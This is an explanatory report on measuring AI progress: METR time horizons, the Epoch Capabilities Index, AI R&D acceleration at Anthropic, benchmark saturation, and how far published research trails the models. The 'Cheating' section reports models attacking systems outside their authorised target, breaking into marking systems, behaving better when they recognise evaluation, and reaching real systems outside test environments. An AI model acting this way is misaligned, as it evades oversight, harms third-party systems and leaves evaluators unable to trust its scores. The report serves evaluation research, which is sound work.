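By May 2026 METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few long tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new tests of skills that matter for AI research and development (R&D). They included more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, capability continued to grow exponentially on tasks whose results a computer can check.

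Models did worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One reason may be that companies train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many solutions and the training process rewards the ones that work. Such training is much easier for mathematics and programming than for a task like choosing a research direction, where it may take years to learn whether the choice was right.

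Models are improving at judgment too. METR rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

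METR's figures mainly concern software. The broader *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch assumes that each model has a single level of capability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, and that a model's expected result on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes that difficulty. Fitting all the results together lets Epoch compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks they were run on.

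Epoch estimates that the best score on its index has risen 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen only slightly faster, at 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the company's data.

A steady 14 points a year sounds much less dramatic than time horizons that multiply every few months, but the two are compatible. Among the models that METR has tested, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to the writer Ramez Naam. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls this a rule of thumb. With it, the arithmetic is

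14 points a year / 5 points per doubling = 2.8 doublings a year,

or one doubling every 4.3 months. At 15 points a year it is exactly four months. In two years the index might go from 140 to 168, which looks modest on a graph, while a one-hour horizon would grow to about 48 hours. The index behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon, so steady growth in the index is exponential growth in hours.

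Equal increases on either graph do not necessarily represent equal gains in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI works like degrees Celsius, where one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat. The index alone doesn't show whether five more points greatly change what a model is useful for, and the same is true of an extra hour on the time horizon.

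The conversion helps with the dispute over acceleration, because a shorter doubling time means more points a year on the index. Progress seems to have sped up around 2024. Epoch AI found a faster rate on three measures, but all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics. A fourth, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data on it and could easily have missed one. Since then, Epoch's index has risen at a fairly constant rate. The main evidence for a second acceleration comes from inside Anthropic.

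### How much AI speeds up AI research

Four METR researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined scores of unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared a week later. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its conclusions at length (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors).

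METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its most specific evidence was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to train models, was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration, with a lot of uncertainty, to the use of AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

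Anthropic's employees report speed-ups far greater than a doubling. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, their estimates of how much faster the latest model let them work went as high as 12 times. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May 2026, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and pointed to earlier research showing that people estimate such speed-ups poorly.

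If only the models Anthropic has released are counted, the index can also be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth, but the unreleased models are evidence against that reading. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also matched the data well. This is a forum comment based on a handful of points, but 1.63 is within METR's range and would still be a considerable acceleration.

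The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. Naam says that much of Anthropic's faster progress came from catching up with its rivals, which would not speed up the frontier as a whole. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding could be consistent with METR's about training compute, because companies also spend on staff and experiments. METR adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any acceleration measured against it.

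METR's findings are much better evidence than a company's own announcement, but readers can check little of the material behind them. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this material could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions and to say where they relied on removed material. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics already doubted whether METR could act as a check on Anthropic, since it depends on the company's cooperation for access.

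AI agents did less impressively in a July 2026 experiment by METR. It tested them on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, gained only about 1% and 1.5%. But these agents worked alone, whereas Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant. An assistant can save a researcher a lot of time even if it can't find many improvements by itself.

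If AI speeds up AI research, progress could feed on itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes how more capable models supply more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which produces more capable models. A shortage of computing power for experiments could limit how much the extra labour increases that effort. Davidson argues that a doubling of speed from labour has already ruled out the strongest claims about this bottleneck, but that the bottleneck could still take effect later. METR saw no major obstacle for the following 12 months, though it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and said it was not confident.

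### Reliability and real work

Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. He has a point, since at an 80% success rate even Mythos Preview, which has the longest horizon in the table, had a horizon of only about four hours, according to Naam. But the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates on METR's tasks, so a stricter standard only delays when models meet it, as in the earlier example of the employer. If the 80% horizon is always a tenth of the 50% horizon and both double every four months, the delay is about 13 months.

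Naam's own objection is more serious, because he argues that progress on real work is slower as well as later. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have published on how their researchers use AI agents. By his calculation, the agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. METR-style horizons estimated from ECI scores are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

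Part of that difference comes from how METR defines task length. METR times people who are new to a project. An expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster, so the same work counts as a much shorter task inside a company. Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. If the gap stayed at 33 times, AI's time horizon on real work would trail METR's graph by about 20 months. Naam says the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks rose much more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026.

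OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. As a rough check, one can use the formula given earlier to draw a logistic curve through the two success rates for each of those months, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the midpoints of the two ranges on a logarithmic scale).

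| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 18 months |

So the same data support both sides. At 50% success, progress on OpenAI's real tasks was nearly as fast as on METR's. At 80%, it was several times slower, and the October figure is close to Naam's. But two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% horizons are well below the range of task lengths those points cover. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the success rates understate the progress.

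Length is also only part of what makes real tasks hard. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. An average horizon for "AI research" hides these differences, and a company that needs serving code may benefit little from agents that can monitor training runs.

### Which speeds to use

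A comparison with slower institutions needs a range of speeds.

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 3 times | METR's trend for 2019–2025 |
| 4 months | 8 times | METR's trend since 2023; Epoch's index at five points per doubling |
| 3 months | 16 times | METR's trend since 2024 |
| 2 months | 64 times | Anthropic's index since October 2025, if the same conversion applies |

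For software and other work that a computer can check, the best central estimate is that AI's time horizon doubles every four months. Three months is a reasonable fast case. Seven months is the slow case, and a tracker that cannot keep up at that speed has a problem whichever estimate is right. The two-month figure comes from dprkay's reading of Anthropic's index at about 29 points a year. It describes one company, and nobody has shown that a five-point rise on that index also doubles the time horizon, so it is better to treat it as a warning than as a measurement.

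There is no established doubling time for work that depends on judgment, or that has to be right most of the time without supervision. OpenAI's figures suggest that it could be longer than a year, but they cover only seven months at one company. A hospital deciding whether to let an AI agent work unsupervised therefore can't assume that the agents available to it are improving at the rate shown in METR's graph. A security team defending against automated attacks, however, has good reason to plan for a doubling time of four months or less, because an attacker can check at once whether an attack has worked and can tolerate many failures.

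## Why tests of AI models go out of date

METR ran short of tasks long enough to test the newest models. Most benchmarks similarly reach saturation, when the best models score so high that the results no longer distinguish between them. On an Epoch AI podcast, the host Anson Ho said that most benchmarks last for months before this happens, and very good ones perhaps for a year or two.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) presents GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as the typical example of a test that has gone out of date. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, compares six recent models on GPQA's Diamond subset. All six scored between 92.6% and 96.0%, a spread of about seven questions out of 198. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came second with 95.3%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer test of work at a computer's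 command line, Gemini 3.8 Flash came last with 19.1%, while Astra scored 57.9%. A buyer who looked only at GPQA would think Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra were almost equal.

### From first question to retirement

To build a benchmark, people write tasks that current models fail, which takes a lot of expert labour. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has 2,500 questions across dozens of academic subjects. Scale AI, which helped organise the exam, counts nearly 1,000 contributors from more than 500 institutions. The contributors competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is smaller but harder. Its top level, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist several days.

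Test designers also need a cheap and reliable way to mark answers. On FrontierMath, a model submits a short program that returns its answer, and a computer checks the result. This lets Epoch test many models, but it excludes questions whose answers are arguments or judgments.

Comparing models with people requires testing people too. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of small puzzle games whose rules the player must work out. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public played the games before launch and were paid $115 per 90-minute session plus $5 per game completed. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it. This excludes people who gave up, so the baseline is more demanding than it sounds. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*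 (2026) estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

Testers often produce the first scores in a hurry. When Epoch AI ran xAI's Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48 unpublished problems. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that, because the work was "highly time-sensitive", Epoch sent those problems straight to scoring, which usually marks them wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%.

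Test conditions change as models improve. In November 2025, Epoch raised its limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models kept reaching it. Epoch reran only some recent, high-performing models, so an older model's score might come from a test with the lower limit.

Test designers eventually replace the test. ARC-AGI-3 is the third in its series, and ARC Prize is already considering what the next one should measure. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) compare this cycle to a snake eating its own tail, and attribute saturation partly to better models and partly to test questions that have probably entered the training data.

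### How long a benchmark stays useful

Four well-known benchmarks had reached very different points by September 2026.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score at launch | High score in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 8.3% | 65.0% (Claude Fable 5.1, with tools) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | single digits | 95.0% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 6.3% | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, corrected problems) |
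| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | under 1% | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, two set-ups) |

A benchmark says little about differences between models when nearly all of them fail or nearly all of them succeed. If its informative range runs from 5% to 95%, one can estimate how long a benchmark will last from how fast scores move through that range. Percentages are a poor unit for this, because going from 50% to 55% usually takes much less improvement than going from 94% to 99%. Log-odds work better. If p is the fraction of tasks a model solves, its log-odds are

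ln(p / (1 − p)).

At 5% this is −2.94 and at 95% it is +2.94, so the informative range is 5.9 units wide. If scores follow the S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index assumes, steady growth in capability raises the log-odds by the same amount each month. If that amount is r, the benchmark's useful life in months is

5.9 / r.

In July 2025, the best model on FrontierMath Tier 4 was OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved 3 of the 48 unpublished problems, or 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6%. In log-odds, this is a rise from −2.7 to +3.7, or 0.46 a month, which gives Tier 4 a useful life of about 13 months.

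According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), Epoch repaired 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7 in June 2026, between the two scores. If no model could have got credit for those 19, o4-mini had really solved 3 of about 30 answerable problems, or 10%. The increase then shrinks to 5.9 units and the useful life becomes 14 months, so the correction makes little difference to the estimate.

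The small number of problems matters about as much. Astra's score corresponds to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems in the corrected set, and if it had missed one more, the estimate would have been about a month and a half longer. Progress was also far from steady. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38% of Tier 4 in early 2026, before the correction, and about two-thirds of the rise in log-odds came after that. Some of that later rise came from correcting the problems.

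ARC-AGI-2's useful life was 14 to 20 months, depending on which single-digit score is used as the starting point. ARC-AGI-3's was about half a year, even using the lower of Astra's two scores. That estimate is rougher because the test scores efficiency as well as success. Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* says that the chance of a mathematics benchmark lasting more than a year is "shrinking fast". These results are consistent with that claim, though four benchmarks are too few to establish a trend.

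Humanity's Last Exam has lasted longer than expected. The paper introducing it said models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025, but the best score was still 48.4% on 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). If scores keep rising at their average rate since launch, the exam's useful life will be about three years. That estimate may be too high, because human experts score only about 90% in their own fields. If some of the official answers are wrong, models' scores will level off before they reach 95%.

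A benchmark that lasts 13 months covers a limited range of capability. Time horizons that double every four months grow about tenfold in that time. If the benchmark's developers aim its tasks at current models and spend six months writing them, almost half of its useful life is over before launch. They can write harder tasks to allow for this, but every model may then score close to zero at first, and researchers would learn little from the early results.

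### Faulty questions

Errors in a test can make its scores misleading long before models approach the maximum. Expert mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's problems and vetted each other's work, and Epoch originally estimated that 7% of the problems were wrong. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later, it released a corrected version in which it had repaired 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%.

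Digital Applied (2026), a technology consultancy's blog, reports that scores then rose for all models while the rankings stayed similar. A wrong official answer penalises every model that solves the problem correctly, so a faulty test can still identify the best model while understating how close they all are to mastering the subject.

The errors may have made models look as if they were nearing a limit. By October 2025, models had together solved 57% of FrontierMath problems at least once. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that repeated attempts by the same models would not get beyond 70%. The later review left 58% of the problems unchanged. The similarity to 57% may be a coincidence, since a model could sometimes get credit for a problem with an error in it. But errors in the test probably explain why models failed to solve some of the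 problems.

### Questions the model has seen

Contamination means that a model has seen the test material in training, so it can answer from memory. OpenAI reports an example from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on it, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Because information about the older flaws may have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second set from flaws that appeared between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, and Sol scored 5.5%.

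The newer flaws may also be harder, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. Either way, the old test understated the relative gap between the models. Astra scored about a quarter higher than Sol on the old flaws and seven times as high on the new ones.

Another way to look for contamination is to keep some questions secret. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 unpublished Tier 4 problems, while Epoch AI withheld the other 20. If that access had helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the withheld ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but it doesn't support the suspicion that OpenAI's models had memorised the answers.

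Keeping a test's questions secret does not stop a company from training its model on similar ones. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026, far above any earlier model, the company gave no explanation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes targeted training as a plausible factor and reports that independent tests suggested narrower gains. Practising on similar puzzles is a legitimate way to get better at them, but it becomes a problem when readers take the score as a measure of how the model handles unfamiliar tasks in general.

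### The software around the model

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test. It gives the model the task, carries out its actions and controls what it can remember. On the day OpenAI released Astra, ARC Prize published results from two harnesses:

- With the Standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 62.7%.
- With the Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory features that OpenAI designed, its best score was 99.9%.

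A few weeks earlier, when Sol was doing badly on the games, OpenAI's researchers had noticed that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record reached 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material instead of deleting it. With these changes to its memory, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

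The harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort setting did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points higher than its best score in the Standard harness.

News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's official score of 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the site's own launch coverage did this. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

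ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness so that people can compare companies on equal terms. But the 99.9% figure is closer to Astra's capability, because OpenAI's customers can turn on the same memory features. A regulator who had seen only the official scores that summer would have badly underestimated what Sol could do in these games.

Safety measures cause a similar confusion. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines some questions about subjects such as biology, and an older model, Opus 4.8, can answer them instead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, found that this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its index, so Fable 5 ranked first with some help from the older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 ranked much lower where testers counted refusals as failures. Counting them that way probably makes sense for someone who wants a helpful product, but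 not for someone worried about what the model could do without its safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show that the model is unable to answer.

### Cheating

A model can also get the right answer in a way the test's designers did not intend. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack anything outside their authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did.

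Cheating of this kind makes a score ambiguous. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30, and gets the answers to the other 20 by breaking into the marking system. Its score is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 62.5% if the testers discard those 20 runs. None of these is clearly correct. The model might have solved some of the 20 honestly if cheating had been impossible, and on a security test the break-in is evidence of skill. The difference between 50% and 70% is 0.85 in log-odds, which equals nearly two months of progress at the rate seen on Tier 4.

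Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them. If a model behaves better when observed, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves when it isn't. In 2026, models under test also reached real computer systems outside the test environment, and developers then stopped some of the testing.

### Too little time before a release

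New models now arrive every few weeks. Anthropic published the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It published the card for Opus 5 on 24 July, 45 days later, and the card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 39 days after that.

Outside testers get only part of that interval. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say they now have days instead of weeks to study a model before its release. They often share one connection with a usage cap, so they can't make up for lost time by running more tests at once. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), ARC Prize says it ran ARC-AGI-3 at only one of the model's reasoning settings "due to the short testing window".

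Some of the most informative tests can't be done in a few days. MirrorCode, which Epoch developed with METR, lets a model spend weeks rebuilding a real program from scratch. METR's study at Anthropic took 11 weeks, and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in the middle of it.

Testers can continue after the release, which is good enough for many purposes. A company choosing software, for example, can wait a month for a better comparison. The short time for testing before release matters most when the results are supposed to affect the decision to release the model. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that even testing before release comes too late, because a dangerous model could do harm during training or in the developer's own tests. On that view, testers need much earlier access rather than a few more days before the launch.

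Cost also limits testing. ARC Prize's cheapest run of Astra with the Standard harness cost $26,098. Testing this one model on one benchmark, at six reasoning settings in both harnesses, cost about $358,500 in total. Paying 500 human players for one session each would cost $57,500 before bonuses.

For security tests, writing the questions can cost more than running them. A client asked the testing company EquiStamp for a harder version of a popular benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that he would have to buy the flaws on the exploit market, where a single one can cost $50,000 to $100,000. The questions would lose much of their value once the software's makers learned of the flaws and fixed them.

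No general rule requires developers to give testers access to their models, so testers depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. Chan says testers "have to stay on their good side", and he thinks this explains both the short testing windows and the limited access. If he is correct, a right of access would help more than additional staff and faster methods would.

### What old tests still show and new ones can measure

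A saturated benchmark can still show that a model meets a minimum standard. A model that gets 96% on GPQA clearly can answer graduate-level science questions with definite answers. The test can also show that a later model has become worse or that a cheap one falls short, but it can't identify the best of several strong models.

A high score shows a model's minimum ability only if the model earned it fairly, so testers first have to rule out contamination and undetected cheating, which raise scores. Faulty answer keys, a poor harness, network errors and refusals usually lower scores, so a low score is weak evidence of a limit, as Sol's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

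Authors can also link tests together, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, so that they can still measure progress after each test saturates. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Epoch tested the method on simulated data in which AI progress suddenly doubled in speed, and it reliably detected the change within two to three months. That is fast enough to be useful even when each benchmark lasts only a year. However, the method needs a steady supply of new benchmarks, and any errors they share carry over into the index.

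Models still have plenty of room to improve on some new tests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a best score of 56% on MirrorCode in July. It also introduced EBR-bench, which tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complicated board game repeatedly, and reported little evidence that they do.

FrontierMath Erdős, launched in September, is harder still. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 important unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with 72 hours and $300 of computing. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Astra solved two, or 3%, and that four other models solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets.

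The design addresses several common faults. Models submit their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so grading doesn't rely on official answers that could be wrong. Nobody had solved any of the problems by August 2026, so no model trained before then can have memorised a solution. As solutions appear, Epoch can drop the problems solved before a model's training ended and compare models on the rest.

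But a Lean proof can take far more work than an ordinary one. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem in 18 pages, and a later Lean version of the proof ran to 1.2 million lines of code. Astra may therefore be able to solve more than 3% of the problems with ordinary proofs.

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking, says in the essay on classic benchmarks that the old tests used only text, had answers that were easy to mark, took an expert a few hours and relied on experts being better than the models. He says that new tests have to drop at least one of these features. This usually makes them slower or more expensive. MirrorCode has longer tasks and needs weeks of computing. FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that experts haven't been able to solve, and Epoch's run cost about $20,000. When answers aren't easy to mark, people have to be paid to judge them. Lambert (2026) argues in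 *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that raising a model's score is expensive, but companies know how to do it much better than anyone knows how to create a meaningful test for the most advanced models.

Test authors can keep up for now, but it is getting harder. FrontierMath Erdős will help show how long they can continue. If scores on it rise as fast as they did on Tier 4, the best model will reach 95% around November 2027. Mathematicians have tried and failed for decades to solve many of its problems, so the test could easily last much longer. If it doesn't, test authors will have to find problems harder than some of the best-known open questions in mathematics.

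## How far published research trails the models

Testers can publish a benchmark score within days of a model's release. A research paper takes longer because researchers have to design an experiment, run it, write it up and answer reviewers. Developers may release several newer models in the meantime. The *evaluation lag* is the time between a model's release and the publication of a study that tests it. In 2026, several researchers measured this lag or something close to it.

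### Eighteen months in medicine

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) draws on 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical papers, covering January 2023 to June 2026. It measures the lag for the 5,775 records that named a model with a known release date in the title or abstract, counting from the release of the newest such model. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in spring 2026. With a four-month doubling time, an eighteen-month lag produces the 23-fold gap in the earlier example.

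The lag would have risen even if researchers had never changed what they studied. Once a developer stops releasing new versions of a model, the model gets one quarter older every quarter, and so does the lag of each new paper about it. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they were studying in 2023. The mean lag would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter and reached 10.92 quarters by spring 2026. It actually grew by 0.329 quarters per quarter, so by moving to newer models, researchers cancelled out

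1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%

of the ageing (95% confidence interval 50% to 65%). To keep the lag steady they would have had to cancel all of it.

The rise probably overstates how much worse the problem has become, because the count begins when ChatGPT was about two months old. Suppose some studies always take three months and others always take two years. The first papers about a new technology will all come from the quick studies, and the slow ones will appear later. The mean lag will therefore rise for two years and then level off, even though nobody has slowed down. A continued rise in 2027 and 2028 would be much better evidence that researchers are falling further behind.

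A second difficulty is that OpenAI has replaced the model inside ChatGPT several times, so an abstract from 2025 that mentions only "ChatGPT" may describe a test of GPT-4o. Bin Tareaf and colleagues put "ChatGPT" in the same family as GPT-3.5, the model the product used at launch, and treat that family as discontinued. The 2,070 records that named either one had a median lag of eight quarters, compared with one quarter for GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Counting a test of GPT-4o as a test of GPT-3.5 makes the measured lag much too long.

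Without the discontinued families, the lag grew more slowly, by nearly three months a year. If every study had used the earliest version of the family it named, the lag across all records would have grown by about eight months a year. The true rate is probably between the two.

In a smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) checked dates by hand for 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). In 35 of the 40, at least one of the tested models already had a successor from the same company.

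Iacono chose the papers for variety, coded them alone and produced the audit in two days with help from GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, so his medians don't describe research in general. But the lag varied widely among the papers he chose. The newest model was 11 days old in one paper and 939 days old in another. Three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 used models between 455 and 722 days old, so a recent paper doesn't necessarily contain recent evidence.

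### How far behind the best model

A model's age is a rough guide to how outdated a test of it is, because companies release strong and weak models at the same time. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures the gap by capability instead. Gringras and Salahshoor identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education, out of 112,303 that matched their search terms. They scored the tested models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and compared them with the best public model at the time of the test.

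Across 12,668 papers, the median gap between the models tested and the frontier was 10.45 points, compared with 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The frontier has recently advanced 14 to 15 points a year, so this gap represents almost nine months of progress. The gap excludes the months spent on writing and peer review because it is measured at the time of testing.

Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it for the rest. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months.

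The difference could arise because the estimated dates are too late, so that the tested models are compared with a frontier that did not yet exist when the researchers ran their tests. An error of about six months would be enough to produce the extra seven points, and in that case most researchers start with fairly current models and fall behind afterwards. Alternatively, people who record their test dates may be more careful in general and choose better models, in which case the large gap is real for most of the literature. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so it is safest to say that the typical paper tests models three to nine months behind the frontier, before counting any delay in publication.

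Gringras and Salahshoor also found that the gap was growing by 4.07 points a year. Faster progress at the frontier can explain only part of this growth. If frontier progress had sped up from 7 points a year to 14, a constant nine-month delay would have widened the gap by about five points once, but at four points a year it widens that much every 15 months. The trend relies on the same estimated dates as the larger gap, so its narrow confidence interval (3.75 to 4.45) understates the uncertainty.

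Some of the gap arises because researchers test cheaper models rather than older ones. They often use GPT-4o mini, for example, when GPT-4o is available. Many papers also leave out the settings they used. Among papers on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether that feature was on. A change in settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, so readers who don't know the settings can't tell whether a low score reflects the model or how it was tested.

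### Researchers also switch models sooner

*The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) offers some evidence that scientists are speeding up. Trišović, of MIT, followed 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cited them. She counted only papers that used a model for part of the research, such as classifying documents, and not those that merely mentioned one. For each model, she estimated the time from release to peak use, and its lifespan, meaning how long its use stayed above half of that peak.

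With each later year of release, models peaked 27% sooner and had a 23% shorter lifespan. Models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, those from 2022 after two years, and those from 2023 after a year and a half.

That last figure means that scientists used a model most when it was about 18 months old, which is close to the mean lag in medicine. On these figures, scientists were fewer doublings behind the frontier than in 2019, even though the frontier was moving faster. A four-year delay allows nearly seven doublings at a doubling time of seven months, while an 18-month delay allows four and a half at a doubling time of four months.

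The most recent figures are the least reliable, though. Trišović's data end in 2025, so she could not have observed a 2023 model that peaks in 2027. She also excluded models whose use was still rising, which tends to remove the models slowest to peak from the latest years. She fitted a quadratic curve to each model's annual counts, but a model from 2023 has at most three. A quadratic can pass exactly through any three annual counts, so a good fit is not evidence that the curve is right. Her results held when she required models to have a minimum age, and the decline from 2019 to 2022 does not depend on the three-point curves. It is reasonable to believe that scientists now switch models sooner, but the exact rate is uncertain.

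### Does careful research have to be late?

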